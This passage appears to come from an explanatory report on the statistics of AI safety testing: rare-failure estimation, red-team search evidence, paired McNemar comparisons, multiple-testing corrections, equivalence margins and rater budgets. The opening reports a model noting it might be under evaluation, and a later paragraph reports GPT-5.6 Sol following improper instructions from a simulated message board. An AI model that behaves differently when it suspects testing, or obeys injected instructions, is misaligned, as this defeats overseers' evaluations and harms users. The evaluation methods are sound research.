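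A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, both for this reason and because Apollo had little time for testing.

### Getting more evidence from each trial

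A fixed list of prompts is an inefficient way to test for rare failures because safe and unsafe models give the same result on almost every prompt. In red teaming, people or AI attackers search for failures and adapt their prompts to the model's answers. A search that usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones gives much more evidence per trial than a fixed list.

Kaur imagines a search that has a 90% chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model and a 10% chance in an acceptably safe one. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one-ninth of their previous value (0.10/0.90). With a fixed list and failure rates of 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the safe one, the same reduction would take about 4,400 safe answers with no failures.

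The gap between a search's chances of finding a failure in the unsafe model and in the safe model matters more than its success rate against unsafe models. If the search also had an 85% chance of finding a failure in the safe model, five independent searches that found nothing would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 7.6. If both chances were 90%, finding nothing would be no evidence at all. An attack success rate on an unsafe model is only one of the two probabilities needed to work out how strong the evidence is when a search finds nothing.

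The advantage is smaller per prompt than per trial, because a search with a hundred attempts, each based on the last, counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker or random seed. The conclusion is also different, because a search that finds no failures suggests that they are hard to find, not that ordinary users will rarely encounter them.

To estimate the first probability, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. An older model can sometimes serve as the control. In an OpenAI test with a simulated message board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions from the board in 52% of samples and Astra in none. A model as susceptible as Sol would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing even 12 independent samples. The test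 is therefore good at ruling out a problem as common as Sol's, but a model that passes could still have a much rarer one.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also estimate how often it fails without waiting for rare failures to occur naturally. In importance sampling, they alter the model so that it fails often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same answer, relative to the altered model. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

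Reichherzer and colleagues combined this approach with extrapolation from an altered version of the model. They reversed the effect of the safety training and continued in the same direction, past the original model, until failures were common. They estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled answers, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. This weakens Kaur's case, based on counts of independent trials, that rare harms are beyond the reach of affordable testing. But the estimates are for specified failures on chosen prompts, so evaluators still need to know which prompts users will send.

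Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the number of prompts instead. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that the larger set comes from the same source as the test prompts, and their forecasts can vary considerably depending on which prompts are tested.

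## When a difference between two models is real

Model A gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 200 prompts and model B to 14. To tell whether this gap of 5 percentage points could be due to chance, the developer needs an interval around the gap itself, not just one around each rate. The width of that interval depends on whether the analysis accounts for both models having answered the same prompts.

### Separate samples and pairs

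Suppose first that each model had answered its own 200 prompts. The chance errors in the two rates would then be unrelated, and their variances would add:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.3² + 1.8²) = 2.9 points

The 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.7 to 10.7 points. Model B could be slightly worse than A, or it could avoid nearly all of A's unsafe answers, so the result doesn't show which model is safer.

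In fact the models answered the same prompts, and the developer can compare them prompt by prompt:

| | Model B: unsafe | Model B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: unsafe | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Model A: safe | 3 | 173 | 176 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

Score each prompt 1 if only A's answer was unsafe, −1 if only B's was, and 0 if the labels matched. The average score is (13 − 3)/200, which is the 5-point gap again. The discordance rate, d, is the share of prompts on which the labels differ. Here it is 16 out of 200, or 8%, and the standard error is

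√((d − gap²) / N) = √((0.08 − 0.0025) / 200) = 2.0 points

The interval now runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points and excludes zero.

Pairing helps because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. If their failures were unrelated, both models would give unsafe responses to one or two of the same prompts, but they do so on 11. A different sample with more of these hard prompts would raise both failure rates and leave the gap much the same. The formula for separate samples includes this shared variation in the uncertainty about the gap. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of the estimated gap by twice the covariance of the two models' scores. For A and B, this cuts the variance by 55%, the same reduction as using 2.2 times as many prompts.

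The overlap between the failures matters as much as the totals. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to draw an unsafe response from only A or only B. Here the 16 prompts split 13 to 3, with A unsafe more often. The probability of 13 or more being unsafe only for A would be 1.1%, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.02. If A and B had shared only 2 unsafe prompts instead of 11, the split would be 22 to 12 and p would be 0.12, although the rates would still be 12% and 7%.

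Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has harmed it. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its numbers less precisely scored 0.79 points below the original across several benchmarks (p ≈ 0.00002). They calculate that for typical models of this kind, treating the two scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They use a one-sided test because they look only for losses. For A and B, a one-sided test would give p = 0.01, but a developer can use that smaller value only if they chose the direction before seeing the results.

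Many developers publish only the two rates, which rules out McNemar's test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Model A's score has a standard error of 2.3 points, close to the gap's actual paired standard error of 2.0. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the rule may fit unsafe rates less well.

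### Overlapping intervals

Model A's own interval runs from 7.5% to 16.5% and model B's from 3.5% to 10.5%. They overlap, although the gap is significant.

Two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap only if the gap between the models exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 8.0 points here. With separate samples, a gap of 5.7 points is already significant at the 5% level, because independent errors partly cancel and the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than SE_A + SE_B. In a paired comparison, 3.9 points is enough. When the two standard errors are equal, requiring that the intervals don't overlap is like testing separate samples at a level of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

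Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence that two models differ, but an overlap doesn't rule out a difference. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for secure code, notes that the intervals of its strongest and weakest models on Python tasks don't overlap (10.6% to 19.3% against 1.6% to 6.1%). It treats the order of the models in between as approximate because their intervals overlap. That caution is reasonable, but a paired test on the shared tasks might separate some of them.

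### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the approximate formulas are:

separate samples: N for each model = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / gap²

pairs: N = 7.85 × d / gap²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 12% to 7%, the developer needs about 540 prompts per model if each model gets different prompts, or about 250 if both get the same prompts and their results differ on 8% of them.

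| Gain from 12% | Separate samples, prompts for each model | Shared prompts, 8% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 16,000 | about 6,300 |
| 2 points | about 3,800 | about 1,600 |
| 5 points | about 540 | about 250 |
| 10 points | about 100 | impossible (about 80 at 10% discordance) |

A 10-point gain is impossible at 8% discordance because the gap can't be larger than the share of prompts on which the models differ. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many prompts. Clusters of similar prompts raise all of these sample sizes, and the exact McNemar test needs somewhat more prompts than the formula suggests. With 200 prompts, the exact test had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, so the developer was a little lucky to detect one.

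Similar arithmetic helps in reading published changes. The model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that violations fell by 1.35 points on a text safety test and 5.45 points on a multilingual one, compared with the previous model. At 8% discordance, the first change would be significant only with at least about 1,700 prompts, and the second with at least about 100. The card gives neither the number of prompts nor the discordance. It states that Google DeepMind expects these automated results to vary, and that people reviewed the flagged answers for serious violations.

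Kübler and colleagues show that removing prompts on which two models always agree leaves the test's power unchanged. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions on which a model's score was likely to change. The prompts to remove have to be chosen using results from earlier models, not the results under test. Removing prompts also inflates the gap between the two models' scores. If the developer dropped 100 prompts that neither model ever fails, A and B would score 24% and 14%, and the 5-point gain would become 10 points.

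Extra runs are more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, so more of the remaining variation comes from randomness in each model's answers. In the earlier example, model A always fails on 16 prompts and fails half the time on another 16. Suppose model B always fails on 8 and fails half the time on 12. Running each model ten times instead of once would cut the standard error of the gap between them from 2.0 to 1.5 points, but would cut the standard error of A's rate alone only from 2.3 to 2.1. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the randomness in models' answers usually exceeds the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points if each model's score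 is also averaged over many runs.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many full runs each AI agent needs in a comparison. If an agent's overall score typically varies by 1.5 points from run to run, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. These counts account only for variation between runs, so the conclusion applies only to the tasks tested, not to similar ones.

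### Why weak tests exaggerate

Suppose model B's true gain is 2 points instead of 5. With 200 prompts and 8% discordance, the standard error is 2.0 points, so an observed gap must be at least 3.9 points to be significant. The test would detect the gain about 17% of the time, and the observed gain would then be at least twice the true one. On average, the significant results would show a gain of 5 points, which is what the developer found.

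The 5-point gap is an unbiased estimate if it would have been reported whatever its p-value. The exaggeration comes from selecting results because they are significant, for example when developers publish only the gains that pass the test. It shrinks as power rises. With 1,600 prompts, the significant results would average about 2.2 points.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the power of its single-model comparisons at 42% to 80%. At 42% power, significant results overstate the true effect by about half on average. The study's main result pools six models and has a power above 99%, so exaggeration is not a concern there. The study also finds no significant correlation across its six models, but the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.70, so it rightly calls the result inconclusive instead of reporting that there is no relationship.

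### Twenty harm categories

The developer may also compare A and B within each of 20 categories of harm. Suppose the models are equally safe in all of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. Half of the false alarms would favour B, so the chance that B falsely appears safer in at least one category is about 40%.

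The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each category would need a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5% of the reported differences will be false. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20, finds the largest p-value that passes, and reports that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

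Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Five differences are significant without correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. Holm suits a developer who will announce that a particular harm has become rarer, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits one who is choosing which categories to investigate.

No correction makes up for having too few prompts per category. If each category has 10 of the 200 prompts, the exact McNemar test can reach the 5% level only if one model fails on at least six prompts that the other passes. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, one model would have to fail on all ten prompts and the other on none.

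People disagree about which comparisons a correction for multiple testing should count. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction over all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have had a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 if tested alone. Someone reading down the whole ranking therefore could not call Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o different, though someone who had planned from the start to compare only those two fairly could. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so used an unpaired test. A paired test might have separated all eight pairs of neighbours.

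Readers can trust such a choice only if the researchers made it before seeing the data. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) specified 28 of its 40 tests in writing before its main data collection. It labels the other 12 exploratory and reports the Holm correction both across the 28 and across all 40.

### The best of several checkpoints

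Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best score. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 10%. On 200 prompts, each observed rate has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the five observed rates would average about 7.5%, so the selected checkpoint would look about 2.5 points better than it is. Real checkpoints fail on many of the same prompts, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

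Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and recording how far the winning model's score in each sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling to the full number of tasks, they estimate that the top score is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, depending on the benchmark. The estimate is 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks and 173 competing models. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

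Using a small set of questions to select the best candidate can inflate the measured gain and reduce the real one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran a program that proposes instructions for a model and keeps the best. When the program chose among them using 16 questions, the real gain on new questions was 5.8 points, and the program overstated it by 5.5. With a larger set, the real gain was 11.4 points and the overstatement was 0.7. The program would have reported similar gains of about 11 and 12 points, even though the real gain was about twice as large with the larger set.

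The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes an exception. If model A was itself the winner of an earlier selection on these 200 prompts, its 12% probably looks better than its true rate because of luck, which makes it harder for B to look better than A. The paper proves that an exact one-sided McNemar test on the reused prompts still approves a worthless update at most 5% of the time, if the developer fixed the recipe for the update before seeing the selection results. Reuse also saves money because A's answers already exist, so 256 new answers give the developer 256 pairs instead of 128. The protection works only in this case, and reusing prompts on which B was the winner would exaggerate B's gain.

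### Showing that safety did not get worse

Developers often claim that a new model is as safe as the old one. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as "generally on par" with its predecessors on image inputs, apart from a regression on self-harm prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* calls the model's safety results consistent with those of Gemini 3.0 Pro. A test that finds no significant difference can't support such a claim, because a small enough test never finds a significant difference, even if the models differ.

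Suppose the developer trains model B to write better code and wants to show that the resulting model, D, is no less safe. Model D gives 15 unsafe answers and B gives 14. Both models fail on 8 prompts, only B fails on 6, and only D fails on 7. McNemar's test gives p = 1, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to 3.5 points (0.5 + 1.645 × 1.8), so D's true rate of unsafe answers could be 1.5 times B's.

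An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first declares a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then has to show that the true change is smaller. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an increase the size of the margin and one against an equal decrease. Passing both at the 5% level means that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin, and vice versa. The test against an increase is enough to support a claim that safety did not get worse. Model D fails with a margin of 2 points because 3.5 is more than 2.

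Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items, assuming that the true difference is zero:

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / margin² = 6.18 × d / margin²

Models B and D differ on 6.5% of the prompts, so with a margin of 2 points the developer would need about 1,000 prompts. The formula is right for the one-sided claim about safety, but Singh mistakenly presents it as giving 80% power for two-sided equivalence. A two-sided claim can fail in either direction, so the chance of passing is only 60%, and 80% power would require about 38% more items than Singh's tables list.

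Two models can also have nearly equal scores but differ on many individual questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the questions. Some disagreement is random. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items of one type on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. A developer who wants to know whether a new model fails on different prompts, not just on more of them, should first measure how often the old model's results change between runs.

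The equivalence margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all four passed the equivalence test because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In a safety evaluation, however, a 10-point margin could treat a rise in model B's unsafe rate from 7% to nearly 17% as too small to matter.

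Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a margin in advance. Computing the smallest margin that the data would pass, 3.5 points for model D, is not a substitute for declaring one beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures, but only as bounds that exclude larger effects. It also warns that changes too small to detect can build up over successive generations. If each release can be up to 2 points worse than the last without failing a test, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the starting model.

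### Rates that measure different things

A statistically significant difference between two rates means little if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about attack success rates and compares the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, the difference may be significant, but it doesn't show that the new treatment is better.

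Some researchers set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two models' rates. Conceptual coherence means that if the evaluator knew the exact quantities the rates estimate, comparing them would make sense and bear on the claim. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately.

One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. Behind the 89% were 392 answers to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. The 31% came from a single answer per request. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 is

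1 − 0.99^392 = 98%

The same model could therefore have a rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the counting rule. A model ten times as safe, with a 0.1% chance per answer, would score 32% over 392 tries and look far worse than the first model does when tested once. A larger sample of requests would only make this false ranking more statistically significant.

A model's failure rate over many tries can't be calculated from its average single-try rate. Suppose one model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a single-try rate of 1%, but over 392 tries per prompt, the first model fails at least once on 1% of prompts and the second on 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in an experiment with two Llama 2 models. At most settings the single-try rate stayed around 20%, but the rate over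 49 tries rose with the temperature because more prompts had a small chance of failure. Either rate can be useful, and the rate over many tries matters because someone determined to misuse a model will try more than once, but a comparison should use the same rate for both models.

The prompts can make a measurement invalid. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judge that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven are borderline. A model that answers such prompts has a high attack success rate without doing much harm. The judge can also make a measurement invalid if its error rates differ between the two models.

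The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but the second is stricter than necessary for ranking the models. A better-than-chance judge with the same error rates for both models still ranks them correctly, and prompts that are too mild for both models don't necessarily reverse the ranking. Such a comparison can support "B is safer than A on these prompts" but not "B is unsafe 7% of the time". The first condition is necessary even for a ranking. If the developer tested model A alone and model B with a safety filter, the p-value of 0.02 would be correct, but the filter might account for the entire improvement.

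### Tests, intervals or Bayesian estimates

Significance tests are easiest to justify when a decision has to follow a rule. A developer who commits in advance to releasing a model only if p is below 0.05 knows how often the rule will approve a model that is no better. McNemar's exact test keeps that rate at or below 5% even with 16 discordant prompts, where the usual interval is only approximate, and Holm's correction extends this limit to tests across many categories. But the 5% level is a convention with "no deeper meaning", as Kübler and colleagues put it. A p-value also does not measure the size of the gain, since with enough prompts even a gain of 0.1 points would be significant.

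An interval shows how large the difference between two models might be. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports that GPT 5.1 was 3.1 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at spotting unsafe actions, plus or minus 6.2. A test would show only that this difference is not significant. The interval shows that GPT 5.1 might be 9 points better or 3 points worse, so the comparison is too small to determine which model is more accurate. In the same table, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT 5.1 by 16.6 points, plus or minus 5.9, and even the lower end of that interval, 10.7 points, is a large difference. However, many readers check only whether the interval includes zero, which gives them no more information than a test would.

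Bayesian estimates give the probability that B is safer, which is what most readers want to know. They require a starting assumption about the 16 prompts on which the models differ. If every possible split between "only A unsafe" and "only B unsafe" is assumed to be equally likely, the result of 13 to 3 gives a 99.4% probability that B is safer. A sceptic who has seen many announced gains come to nothing might start as though the models had differed on 20 earlier prompts and those had split evenly. That assumption lowers the probability to 95.5% and the best estimate of the gain from 5 points to about 2.2. Moving the estimate towards zero in this way counteracts the tendency of weak tests to exaggerate gains, and a statistical model that pools the harm categories can do the same for 20 comparisons at once. The objection is that the sceptic and the developer can each choose the assumption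 that suits them, and with 16 informative prompts the choice more than halves the estimated gain.

For a published comparison, the paired interval is the best default because it shows both the size of the gain and how uncertain it is. A test is a useful addition when the developer set a rule beforehand, and a Bayesian estimate is a useful addition when it can include earlier evidence. If the developer publishes the four counts (11, 13, 3 and 173), readers can calculate all three and try their own starting assumptions.

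## How many raters each item needs

An evaluator with a fixed budget of N × K labels has to choose between labelling more items (N) and collecting more labels per item (K). With 600 labels, the developer could have 600 of model A's answers labelled once, 200 three times or 60 ten times. Aroyo and colleagues report that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace that number to research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation.

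### How raters add to the uncertainty

Suppose the score is the share of all labels that say "unsafe", and R raters divide the labelling equally between them. Then:

variance of the score = item variance / N + rater variance / R + remaining variance / (N × K)

The item variance reflects how much the answers differ in how unsafe people find them, and the rater variance reflects how much raters differ in overall strictness. The remaining variance includes slips and one rater's unusual opinion of one answer.

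Only adding raters reduces the rater variance, because a rater's habits affect every label they give. A strict rater who labels 200 answers raises the unsafe rate across all of them, and having that person label another 2,000 doesn't average the strictness out. Labels from one rater form a cluster, much like paraphrases of one prompt.

Suppose the item variance for model A is 0.069, the remaining variance is 0.036, and raters' own unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (a variance of 0.0009). The standard error of model A's rate, in percentage points, is then:

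| 600 labels | From 3 raters | From 30 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, three labels each | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 600 answers, one label each | 2.2 | 1.4 |

With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below 1.7 points, however many answers they label. Thirty raters who label 20 answers each cost no more per label than three who label 200 each, but the developer has to train more people.

If the same raters label both models' answers, differences in the raters' strictness largely cancel out of the comparison. But a rater may also be harder on one model's style than on the other's, and only more raters can average out these preferences.

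In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 Bangla sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared the models in the usual way, sentence by sentence, 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly, or 13 after Holm's correction. When they used each rater's average scores as the data instead, no difference was significant.

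The raters' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models' average scores. Leaving out one rater changed which model ranked first in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 is probably too few, because their calculation appears to treat the whole spread of the eight average scores as real. The raters' disagreements alone should produce a larger spread. A test with three raters has very little power, though, so the models may still differ. Rating emoji summaries is also a matter of taste, and raters who apply a clear safety rule should disagree less about which model is better.

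### When one label per item is enough

Evaluators often use human labels to find out which of two classifiers, such as two automated safety judges, is more accurate. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, with a large enough budget, an evaluator is most likely to pick the better classifier by labelling as many items as possible once each. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion smaller cases by computer, and one label per item was always best.

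If each human label is right 80% of the time, the measured gap between the classifiers is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 60% of the true gap. A majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 79% of the true gap, 1.32 times as large. But using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items, with one rater per item, reduces the noise by a factor of √3 = 1.73, which helps more.

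Dorner and Hardt's proof assumes that each label comes from a separately drawn rater, so it doesn't cover a study in which the same three people label every item. They also make exceptions for expensive items and for cases where errors in the human labels favour the worse classifier.

Another exception, more important for safety evaluations, is that one label per item may not be enough for estimating a rate, even though it is good for ranking classifiers. If 12% of answers are truly unsafe and each rater mislabels a random 4% of answers, single labels give an unsafe rate of 15.0% on average, while majority votes of three give 12.4%. Adding more items would make the single-label estimate more precise, but it would still average 15.0%.

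### When more labels per item help

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulation and reached a different conclusion. They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets of human ratings, then generated as many ratings as they needed from those distributions. They also generated ratings from a faithful model, which followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and from a degraded one. Because the faithful model was better by design, a good test should find a significant difference between the two.

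One study found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. For this metric, spending a fixed budget on fewer items with up to 100 ratings each could make the test more sensitive.

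For a metric called wins, adding items was better than adding ratings per item. Wins counts the items on which one model is closer to the human ratings than the other. If the faithful model's error on an item is 0.10 and the degraded model's is 0.12, raising the faithful model's error to 0.11 changes the mean absolute error but not the winner. Extra ratings that make the error more precise therefore affect wins less.

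In 2025, Pandita and colleagues extended the simulation to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with K from 1 to 500 labels per item. Accuracy, the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the most common human label, usually did best with one label per item or very few. Total variation, which compares the model's share of each label with the human share, usually did best with far more labels per item. On data modelled on the DICES safety ratings, total variation needed 500 labels in total with K = 80, and accuracy needed 1,000 with K = 1.

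To compare label shares, an evaluator needs a precise estimate of each item's share. If 60% of people would call an answer unsafe, the share estimated from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 8 points for 40 raters. Accuracy depends only on the most common label, which is often clear after a few votes.

Voting can also hide a model's faults. In these simulations, the models give K labels per item too. Suppose 80% of people call an answer safe and the faithful model says "safe" 80% of the time. If coin flips replace 30% of the degraded model's labels, it says "safe" 71% of the time. With one label each, the models differ by 9 points, but with 100 labels each, "safe" wins the vote for both almost every time. A small K therefore works best for accuracy partly because of how the simulations score the models. Voting can't hide the faults of an automated judge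 that gives only one verdict per item.

Based on these results, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for checking whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item, often over ten, for capturing the range of opinion. It adds that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the evaluator chooses the number of raters per item well.

### Resampling whole raters

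Both simulations treated the labels on different items as independent, as if nobody labelled more than one item. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed the assumption by drawing new samples from real labels in three ways:

- Item by item: draw items at random, then draw K raters separately for each item from the people who labelled it. This breaks the link between a rater's labels on different items, as in the earlier simulations.
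- Whole raters: draw items at random, then draw K raters once and use their labels for every item. This works for DICES, where every rater labelled every conversation.
- Batches: draw batches of items, draw items within each batch, then draw K raters once per batch. This suits a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, in which the same people labelled 20 comments at a time.

All draws are with replacement. In each round, one sample serves as the human labels and a second sample of raters on the same items serves as the faithful model. The degraded model is made the same way, except 30% of its labels are altered at random. After 1,000 rounds, the p-value estimates how often chance would produce as large an advantage for the faithful model.

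On DICES, with 5,000 labels and K = 40, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when raters were drawn separately for each item and 0.045 when each rater was drawn with all their labels. An analysis that ignores who gave each label would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The difference remained significant with 40 raters per item, but with only three, individual raters' habits would have had a much larger effect.

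The table shows the smallest budget that brought the p-value below 0.05, with the best K in brackets. Jensen-Shannon distance also measures how much two sets of label shares differ.

| Metric | DICES, item by item | DICES, whole raters | Toxicity, item by item | Toxicity, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
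| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (10) | 1,000 (10) |

On the toxicity data, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500 labels for four of the study's eight metrics, including accuracy and wins. With one label per comment, 500 labels require 500 separate draws of a rater in the item-by-item scheme but only 25 in the batch scheme. The true increase in budget could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold, because Pandita and colleagues tested no budgets between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500.

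The budgets are also optimistic. The table gives each budget's result at the best of 15 values of K, and an evaluator would not know the best value in advance. The simulated gap between the models is also large. On DICES, altering 30% of the labels lowered the degraded model's accuracy by about 15 points, compared with the 5-point gap between models A and B. When only 20% of the labels were altered and whole raters were drawn, the difference in accuracy on DICES never reached significance, even with 50,000 labels. The difference in mean absolute error reached significance with 2,500 labels and K = 100. Korn and Welty's figure of 1,000 labels therefore depends on a large difference between the models.

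The best number of raters per item (K) is less certain than the effect of tracking raters. For accuracy on DICES, the best K was 1 in the 2025 simulation and 40 in the 2026 simulation, although both treated items as independent. The two studies generate labels and degrade the second model differently, so the advice to add items when measuring accuracy may not hold for every dataset.

The number of raters in a dataset can also affect the result. Each toxicity comment has only about five labels, so drawing 20 raters for it mostly repeats the same opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data. The low best K for toxicity may therefore partly reflect how few people labelled each comment. More datasets would help settle this, but few include the rater identifiers needed to resample whole raters.

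These studies also compare models that predict human labels, as an automated judge does, whereas people label the answers of models A and B directly. Homan and colleagues say their method can be adapted to direct labeling, but the budgets in the table don't apply to it.

### What three to five raters can support

A team with three raters can report what those three people thought, but it can't assume that three other people would agree. If all three labelled both models' answers, the team can say that model B had a lower unsafe rate by their labels and give an interval that accounts for the choice of prompts.

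One conversation in DICES shows how much a safety label can depend on which raters are chosen. A user mentions going to look for a "lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. A majority vote of three people drawn at random from the 96 with a definite opinion would label it safe 30% of the time.

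The team can check whether a result depends on the raters by calculating the gap between the models separately for each rater. Suppose the three raters' labels put model B ahead by 4, 5 and 6 points. The average is 5 points, with a standard error of 0.6. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, so it runs from 2.5 to 7.5 points. If the gaps were 1, 5 and 9 points, the average would be the same but the interval would run from −5 to 15. These intervals estimate the average gap that similar raters would find on the same answers, and they don't include the additional uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

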